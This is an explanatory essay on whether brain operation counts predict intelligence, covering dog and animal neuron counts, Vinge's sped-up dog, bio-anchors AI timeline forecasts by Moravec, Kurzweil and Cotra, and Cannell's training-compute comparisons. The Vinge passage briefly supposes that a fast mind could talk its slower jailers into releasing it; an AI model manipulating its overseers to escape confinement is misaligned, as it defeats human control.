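Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped develop the method of counting neurons in dissolved brains, thinks neurons in the cortex matter most for intelligence. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, she suggests that elephants may fail some tests of self-control because they have too few neurons in the front of the cortex. But an animal can also fail a test because the task bores it.

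#### How well do neuron counts predict ability?

The number of neurons in the cortex or pallium is probably the best simple measure of intelligence, but only by a small margin. Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, found that more innovative birds tend to have more neurons, specifically in the pallium according to the summary in *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, which adds that innovation also rises with both absolute and relative brain size. These measures tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

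Ranking species by cortical neurons also gives some odd results. Cannell gives a long-finned pilot whale about 37 billion, nearly twice his figure for a human. A lion has slightly more than a dog, and a brown bear has as many as a cat. In Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles*, the researcher Benson-Amram says the link between neuron numbers and intelligence is unclear. A raccoon has nearly as many cortical neurons as a dog, and she thinks many of them may serve its sensitive paws.

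The measurements of behaviour are less reliable than the neuron counts. Researchers usually score innovation by collecting published reports of animals finding new foods or new ways to get them, so closely watched species can score higher unless the analysis corrects for the extra attention. Laboratory tests can also favour some species over others, since a task that suits a hand may not suit a beak. Sources differ on how crows compare with apes, and *NSF Workshop Report* claims only that crows match some primates.

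*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* also reports the statistical objection that results depend on which variables researchers choose, and that testing many correlations produces false ones. Comparing 12 measures of the brain with 12 measures of ability would take 144 tests, and about seven would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

So a tenfold difference in cortical neurons is probably evidence that two species differ in intelligence, but a twofold difference is very weak evidence. Güntürkün and colleagues also hold that neuron count isn't enough. They propose four features that complex thought may require, including a large number of neurons in the parts of the pallium that combine information and an area that works like the prefrontal cortex, which mammals use for planning and self-control.

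### The fast-thinking dog

Running the same brain faster would also raise its operation count. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined doing this to a dog and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours.

Vinge used the dog to separate two ways of surpassing humans. He used the term weak superhumanity for a mind that works like a human's but faster. Strong superhumanity would need a different kind of mind, and he thought the difference was profound, though hard to describe. He still saw some value in speed. He argued that someone locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly would find a way to talk them into opening the door.

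In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argued against the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence. Supporters of that idea point out that silicon is much faster than neurons. Walsh answered that a faster dog would still be unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and he agreed that faster computers help because they let programs learn sooner and from more data.

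Chess is evidence against equating operation counts with ability. By Moravec's figures, a dog's brain has twice Deep Blue's computing power, so it performs more than enough operations for world-class chess. But it has no way of using them to play chess, and running it faster would not give it one.

#### Replies to Walsh

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that nobody has run the experiment. He thinks a dog might learn to play decent chess if someone could train it for thousands of years, because its brain is a neural network much like ours. People have taught animals some sign language and simple arithmetic. As evidence that brain structures are flexible, he also cites people who think almost normally despite missing most of their brain tissue. He compares the dog to the Intel 286, an old processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran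 faster.

The 286 comparison is circular. A faster 286 can recognise speech because somebody has written a speech program for it, but whether a dog's brain has anything like the right program is the point in dispute. The people with missing tissue had human genes and grew up among humans, so they show how well a human brain can reorganise itself, not what a dog's brain could become. The point about training is better, because dogs don't live long enough for anyone to know what centuries of lessons would do. Yampolskiy is right that only a simulated dog could settle it.

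He also notes that most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster mind would score higher. Extra speed would help a test-taker who runs out of time, but not with questions they could never answer.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) offers two further replies, that an AI might have more powerful ways of representing the world and that engineers might be able to emulate brains. But both replace the dog's mind with a better one. Vinge's prisoner example suggests that a human emulation running at high speed could be formidable, but a sped-up dog might still have only a dog's intelligence.

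#### Speed and intelligence as separate things

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) settles part of the dispute by assuming that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a mind that only gets faster does not get more intelligent. Either could then grow explosively without the other, but they would work well together. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The first design takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, so both speed and intelligence would pass any limit within that time, if physics allowed it.

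However, we can't learn from a definition what a fast mind could do. Chalmers also proposes measuring intelligence by behaviour, which often has to happen within a time limit, so a dog that thought twice as fast would probably catch more balls. His more useful suggestion is to stop treating intelligence as a single quantity and ask which abilities increase together. Speed also helps with searching through chess moves, but there is no evidence that it would enable a dog to do algebra.

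He similarly argues that, beyond a certain level of accuracy, emulating a brain better doesn't make it more intelligent. Researchers would have to modify the emulation to do that. Vinge allowed for the same exception when he wrote that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different.

A mind that runs faster than its surroundings also gets less information for each thought. Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that if a mind and its surroundings speed up together, the mind notices no change. If only the mind speeds up, it can reason longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it has fewer observations to reason about. A dog's mind running a thousand times faster in an ordinary garden would experience one second as nearly 17 minutes. To have a thousand years of normal experience in nine hours, it would have to run a million times faster in a simulated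 garden that was sped up equally, and simulating the garden would also take computing.

### Faster, larger or better trained

The fast dog shows the limits of using extra computing to run the same network faster. Someone with a thousand times as many operations per second can also run more copies of that network, build a larger one or train a network for longer.

Parallel chips are much better at the last three. In the earlier calculation for a dog's brain on 250 chips, passing on the spikes took 80 microseconds for every simulated millisecond. Even if everything else took no time, that simulation could run at most about 12 times faster than a real dog, and adding chips would not help. So the end of rising clock rates has mostly blocked the route that Vinge and Walsh thought would achieve little, and has limited the others much less.

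There is good evidence that larger networks and more learning can produce new abilities. Walsh himself credits deep learning's progress in speech and vision largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks. He quotes Yann LeCun as saying that earlier networks had not broken records in continuous speech recognition because they "were not big enough".

At 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, a dog's brain would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a thousand years. OpenAI used about a third as many to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. That training adjusted a network designed for text, and GPT-3 can write a passable essay. A dog's brain has a fixed size and learns as dogs learn, so after a thousand years it would still have only a dog's abilities.

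More computing helps only if the method can use it. Hutter notes that many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, and that some reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined problems if they run long enough. On complicated problems, which usually involve learning, they tend to stop improving while their answers are still imperfect. He also sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is, so extra copies don't guarantee a more intelligent decision.

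### Two programs for one task

The number of operations a task takes depends on the program as well as the task. Suppose a chess program looks eight moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and each position has 35 legal moves. Checking every possibility means examining 35<sup>8</sup> final positions, or about 2.3 trillion.

Alpha-beta pruning skips chess positions that can't affect the choice of move. If the program finds that a move loses its queen, and it already has a better move, it doesn't need to check the opponent's other replies. In the best case, when it always looks at the strongest moves first, it examines about 3 million final positions, 750,000 times fewer than a full search, and picks an equally good move.

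Old games consoles show how much the required accuracy affects the computing needed. The Super Nintendo, released in 1990, had a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that copied the console's behaviour exactly needed a computer running at about 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. But in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz computers, with less than a hundredth of that clock rate, using programs that took shortcuts and included fixes for games where the shortcuts failed. The spike-level and chemical models of a brain differ in a similar way, but nobody yet knows which shortcuts would preserve the animal's behaviour.

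Some tasks have no large shortcut. Adding up a million unrelated numbers takes 999,999 additions, however the program is written. A dog's abilities probably include some tasks with large shortcuts and some without, and we can't tell the proportions from a count of its neurons.

A program might therefore need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same task, because it can store one edge detector and use it everywhere, and it can look up an exact address in memory, neither of which neurons can do. Deep Blue is an example of this for one narrow task, chess. No program yet does everything a dog does, from following a scent to reading its owner's mood, so no one knows how many fewer operations a program would need to match a whole dog.

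Reaching a brain's operation count also doesn't guarantee its abilities. The random network run on the K computer was about the size of a dog's brain, but it could not find a bone. The estimates for a dog's tasks span a factor of 10,000 in FLOP/s. A single algorithmic improvement as large as alpha-beta pruning at its best would reduce the hardware required by more than that factor.

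## Have forecasts based on the brain's operation count held up?

These forecasts have been more accurate about hardware than about AI. Supercomputers reached Moravec's 1988 estimate for the human brain several years before his deadline, but when Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 machine with the brain's computing power arrived, such a machine still cost hundreds of times that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the most detailed of its kind, now looks too late, mainly because programs became more efficient much faster than she assumed. Today's language models perform about as many operations per second as a dog's brain is estimated to perform, and they can win mathematics competitions, but no machine has a dog's mix of abilities.

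### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second. He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030.

The supercomputer arrived earlier than forecast. According to Moravec, several machines had passed 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed for about $6 million by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers. Gaming graphics cards costing under $1,000 reached it around 2017, though only on work that keeps thousands of arithmetic units busy.

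By then Moravec had raised the target to 100 trillion operations per second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, because most of the brain's neurons are larger than the retina's. He expected cheap machines to reach the new target in the 2020s, extrapolating from the late 1990s, when computer performance doubled every 12 months. A thousandfold gain takes ten years at that rate, but 26 years at 30 percent a year, the rate at which leading AI chips have become more cost-effective.

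Readers disagree about what Moravec predicted for AI itself. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) imagines a conversation in which Moravec forecasts human-level AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano replied that the sentence about 2010 referred to hardware, and that Moravec seemed to expect the large effects of AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Other readers quoted the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" from Moravec's book, which points to 2028, and a passage about robots working alongside people in half a century. These quotations support the later dates, so it is too early to call Moravec's main forecast a failure.

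His forecasts for robots have clearly failed. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, matched each coming generation of robots to an animal:

| Animal | Computing power | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | almost any simple chore, if someone programs it |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | improve with practice |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | learn by rehearsing tasks in a simulation |

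He thought the lizard-like robots, able to do almost any chore, might arrive by 2010. Personal computers were fast enough by then, but nobody was selling such a robot. He was more accurate when he made a more modest prediction of a low robot vacuum cleaner that learns its way around the home and returns to a dock to recharge. His figure for a monkey is close to the 6 million MIPS that his method gives for a dog, and a single AI chip now exceeds it.

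Kurzweil set a much higher target. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he forecast in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would perform 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second by 2023. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the first Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip. Twenty of these chips would reach Kurzweil's figure for $700,000, which is 700 times his price. Gaming cards provide more computing per dollar, but not 700 times more. With computing per dollar rising 30 percent a year, a 700-fold gap takes 25 years to close.

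### From running a brain to training one

An untrained network, like a newborn brain, can't do much. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore asked when developers could afford to train something like a brain, rather than when a computer could run one. Her target was transformative AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

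The brain still enters the calculation, because its operations per second set the size of the network. A larger network has more parameters to adjust and so needs more training examples. The cost of each example depends on how long the network must run before anyone can tell whether it did well. Multiplying these gives

training total = FLOP/s × seconds per example × number of examples

Suppose, in round numbers, that the network performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, has 10<sup>15</sup> parameters and needs one training example per parameter. If one second is enough to judge an attempt, as it might be when predicting the next word, training takes 10<sup>15</sup> × 1 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. The total rises to 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP if each attempt takes 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), and to 10<sup>36</sup> if it takes a million seconds (about 12 days). Cotra called the time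 needed to judge an attempt the horizon, and people often quote these three totals as a summary of her report.

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so the middle total is 10 billion times larger. Cotra expected the effective computing in the largest training runs to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Effective computing includes gains from better programs as well as more hardware, so halving the operations a program needs for the same result counts as a doubling. At 3.6-fold a year, a 10-billion-fold increase takes 18 years, which gives 2038.

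Cotra's own median was later, partly because she also gave weight to far larger totals, including the more than 10<sup>40</sup> operations performed by all animals' brains over the course of evolution. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* lists her best guess as an even chance of transformative AI by 2050, or by 2040 on aggressive assumptions and by 2090 on conservative ones.

We can calibrate the formula against animals, because machines can already do some of what animals do. A honey bee has about a billion synapses. If each synapse counts as one parameter and performs one operation per second, the formula gives 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP for one-second examples and 10<sup>21</sup> for 1,000-second ones. AlexNet, the network that started the boom in machine vision in 2012, took a little under 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to train. If AlexNet sees about as well as a bee, the one-second version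 is about right for vision. But AlexNet only labels pictures, so the comparison doesn't cover a bee's other abilities, such as flying and finding its way home.

By the same formula, training a network the size of a dog's brain takes about a thousandth of the computing needed for a human-sized one. With 3 percent of the parameters, it needs 3 percent as many examples and 3 percent as many operations per example. The total is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with one-second examples and 10<sup>30</sup> with 1,000-second ones.

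### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

Six years later, one can compare Cotra's growth rates with what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, draws on a comparison that John Crox made in 2025. Crox was checking an update of Cotra's model by Tom Davidson, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. He used measurements and projections from Epoch AI:

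| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and length of training | about × 2.8 | × 3.6 |
| Efficiency of programs | × 1.3 | × 3.0 |
| Effective computing | × 3.6 | × 10.7 |

The 2.8 is the forecast total divided by 1.3. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, so she roughly foresaw the huge data centres of the 2020s. She left out the growing length of training runs, but about three quarters of the shortfall, on a logarithmic scale, came from program efficiency.

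Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study of image recognition. By 2019, according to the study, a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training computation. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 68 percent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly, as they could on a well-defined test. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more inefficiency is left to remove, whereas matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

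A small change in yearly growth shifts the predicted date a lot. The next table applies both rates to the round-number version of her model, starting from GPT-3 in 2020.

| Length of each example | Training total | At × 3.6 a year | At × 10.7 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10<sup>30</sup> | 2033 | 2027 |
| 1,000 seconds | 10<sup>33</sup> | 2038 | 2030 |
| 1 million seconds | 10<sup>36</sup> | 2043 | 2033 |

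Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's full model. Correcting only program efficiency would have moved the date in the middle row to 2031.

We can probably rule out the one-second row. Astral Codex Ten cites tests by METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. The systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours, yet few people would say they have transformed the world. In May 2026, METR estimated that one Anthropic model could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours or more, with 16 hours being the most its tests can reliably measure. The group AI Futures guesses that AI must handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. Handling tasks that long would take slightly more than the 10<sup>36</sup> in the bottom row.

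One sceptical reader questioned whether the error was bad luck, suggesting that Cotra might have adjusted some other number if this one had given a startlingly early date, since forecasters feel pressure to sound reasonable. Alexander replied that there was very little research on the efficiency of programs for her to choose from. His reply is more convincing, though it doesn't rule out the suspicion. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and she attributed the change more to further thought and conversation than to events.

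A more basic criticism is that the model treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the research organisation Apollo Research, said in 2022 that this made the forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

The comparisons so far are between Cotra's forecast and newer forecasts. By most definitions, transformative AI has not arrived, so her estimate of the computing it requires is still untested, although her growth rates have been tested. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating this requirement was the hard part of the problem and that she got it seriously wrong.

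### Does a different design need the same computing?

Yudkowsky thinks the method would have failed whatever growth rates forecasters chose. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. They can't get the other two from the brain, because it only shows what evolution needed using very different methods.

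Yudkowsky's best argument is an analogy with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and engineers could already supply a computer with that much power in the 1940s, but nobody would predict human-level AI on that basis. We can see that such a prediction is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their operation counts seems more sensible only because we know less about how they use computation.

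He also doubts that the brain's operation count is the minimum for a mind, since a good enough designer could build one that needs fewer. A fast processor can do the work of many slow parts one after another, but adding slow parts doesn't speed up steps that must run in sequence. Neurons are also noisy, so a brain may need many of them for a calculation that a chip does exactly with a few transistors. He adds that if the operation counts of evolved brains predicted when engineers would match them, supercomputers should already have the vision and agility of a spider.

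The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Yudkowsky that forecasters should focus mostly on computing because it has changed the most. The computing available to AI researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by only a few. More computing also improves the programs, since it lets people run more experiments. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, objected that a constant number of researchers can still steadily improve algorithms. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning could ever match the Go program AlphaGo with a realistic amount of extra hardware.

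Tests with chess programs support both of them. Christiano reported experiments with Fritz, the 1995 computer world champion, and the much later Stockfish 8. Modern software could have won the 1995 title with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware would have made the same win more than 1,000 times cheaper. By that measure, hardware contributed more. But if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs barely improve with that much computing.

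These results may be explained by each algorithm making good use of extra computing up to a limit, and new algorithms raising that limit. Growth in hardware then looks like the cause of progress as long as researchers keep finding the next algorithm in time, as they have since 2020. Astral Codex Ten notes that the performance of language models has mostly kept improving predictably with effective computing, and that there has been no sudden change of method, which Yudkowsky had thought likely.

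That record is a partial answer to the electricity argument. Operations are a useful measure of what goes into an AI system because developers can use them to predict how much better the next system will be. Nobody has a similar record for converting a brain's operations into a machine's, so this step of Cotra's method is still a guess.

The forecast date depends so little on the estimate of the brain's computing that the model can tolerate a poor one. If effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about a year. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only Cotra's total for a human brain working on tasks of hours to days barely changes her result.

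Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended a modest use of the method. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says most of Yudkowsky's criticism targets assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make. He states his view of what the estimates are for in the title of another essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Even as a bound, though, Cotra's forecast gave too little weight to the next ten years.

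### Animals and machines on one scale

Jacob Cannell proposed a simpler model in 2022. He claims that the ability of a well-designed brain or network depends mainly on its total training computation, meaning its operations per second multiplied by the time it spends learning. He counts the operations an animal's brain performs between birth and maturity (or age 30, for a human), whereas Cotra calculated her training totals from a formula about parameters and examples. He then puts the result on the same scale as the totals for AI systems.

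His figures assume about 1,000 synapses per neuron in most animals, each performing 100 operations per second. That is at least 100 times the real firing rate, but he argues that a chip would need about that many operations to do the same job because it works best on dense grids of numbers. The dog's row is based on his method, using 2.25 billion neurons and 19 months of growing up.

| Learner | Operations per second | Time spent learning | Training total |
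|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10<sup>11</sup> | 12 days | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Lizard | 10<sup>12</sup> | 4 months | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Cat | 10<sup>14</sup> | 8 months | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Dog | 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 19 months | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Raven | 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 3 years | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| VPT (AI, 2022) | | | 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| GPT-3 (AI, 2020) | | | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
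| Human | 10<sup>16</sup> | 30 years | 10<sup>25</sup> |

VPT is an OpenAI program that learned to play the video game Minecraft from 70,000 hours of video and then from rewards. It can make diamond tools, which takes many steps in the right order. Cannell rates its intelligence between a cat's and a raven's, which is about where it ranks by total training computation. He doubts that a cat's brain could learn to do the same, even if the brain's signals were wired directly to the game's controls.

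His critics answered that a patient trainer can teach a cat to respond to commands and do tricks, but VPT can't learn to do anything similar. A game is also far less varied than the real world, and the program may have memorised what human players usually do. Cannell had first written that VPT played as well as expert humans, but withdrew the claim when an organiser of a Minecraft AI competition challenged it. The two sides disagreed just as much about Gato, a DeepMind program that plays games and controls a robot arm. Cannell rated it close to a raven, while one critic thought it less capable than a typical lizard.

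Informed people disagree so much that the rankings are a weak test of the model. The model is also hard to refute, because Cannell claims only that training computation limits ability. A system with plenty of computation but the wrong design or experience can fall short without contradicting him. He expected developers to train many systems with more training computation than a human's total that most people would not consider generally intelligent. He gave a 75 percent chance that most people would consider one generally intelligent by 2032.

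His strongest evidence comes from direct comparisons between neural networks and parts of the brain that do similar work. Networks trained on pictures develop patterns of activity that predict those in the visual cortex, and language models do the same for the brain's language areas. Extending the comparison to a whole cat or dog is much more speculative.

### Is there dog-level AI in 2026?

The leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, so the computation those models perform can only be estimated roughly. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation writes about 180 tokens a second on eight H100s, so it performs about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, close to the central estimate of 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> for a dog's brain.

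The last row assumes that training runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, and that the resulting model has about 2 trillion parameters and writes 100 tokens a second.

| | FLOP/s in use | FLOP spent on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, 19 months | 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>–3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>–2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Human, 30 years | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup>–10<sup>26</sup> |
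| Model with 100 billion parameters | 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Largest model in 2026, on trend | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Both models fall within the dog's range and in the lower half of the human range when measured by running speed. By training, both are above the dog's range, and the larger one is also above the human range. Moravec's original method would therefore predict something like a clever dog, and Cannell's would predict something that could rival a person.

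In mathematics and programming, which a dog could not do however fast its brain ran, training is a much better guide to a model's abilities than operation count. Within about three years, language models went from failing to count reliably to winning mathematics competitions. METR estimates that they can also complete tasks that take people many hours, and those tasks are largely programming.

Robots' physical skills, however, seem narrower than a dog's. Four-legged robots can trot over rough ground and climb stairs, and robot vacuum cleaners map the rooms they clean. Without special preparation, a dog can chase a ball through a park it has never visited, squeeze under a fence after it, follow a scent, notice that its owner is upset and learn a new command from a few treats. Robots have managed some of these things separately, but apparently none combines them.

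Moravec offered an explanation for this pattern in 2000. Seeing and moving feel easy because our ancestors' survival depended on them for hundreds of millions of years. Arithmetic feels hard because our brains are so badly suited to it that tens of billions of neurons can barely handle one digit a second. He calculated that the same brain, rewired as 10 billion arithmetic circuits each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform early computers a millionfold. People were therefore too impressed by machines that could calculate, and they didn't realize how much computing it takes to cross a room.

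But the shortage of computing he had in mind has largely gone, so something else must be holding robots back. One obstacle is power, since a robot has to carry its own supply. At the efficiency of the first Colossus, 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s takes about 45 watts, which a battery can provide, but the top of the dog's range would take 4,500 watts. Cannell also blames the cost of good robot bodies and the time chips lose in moving data. Robots probably also lack experience, because developers can collect trillions of words from the internet but have no comparable record of what it feels like to run, slip and grab something.

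Yann LeCun has made the best-known case that AI has not reached the level of a pet. He used his comparison of synapses with parameters to argue that language models lack something other than size. He said a cat remembers, plans its actions and understands the physical world better than language models do. He still regards them as the wrong route to human-level intelligence and favours systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world.

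The part of his claim about planning has held up poorly. A system that completes a programming task of many hours has to keep track of a goal, choose steps and recover from mistakes over far longer chains of steps than any cat does. His point about the physical world has held up better, as the robots show. Cannell replies that a cat's cortex only directs walking and jumping, while older parts of its brain produce the detailed movements. He thinks VPT's method could learn to behave like a cat in a realistic simulation, given video from cats' eyes, ready-made movements and perhaps ten times the computing. His critics expect it to fail if the simulation is as varied as the real world.
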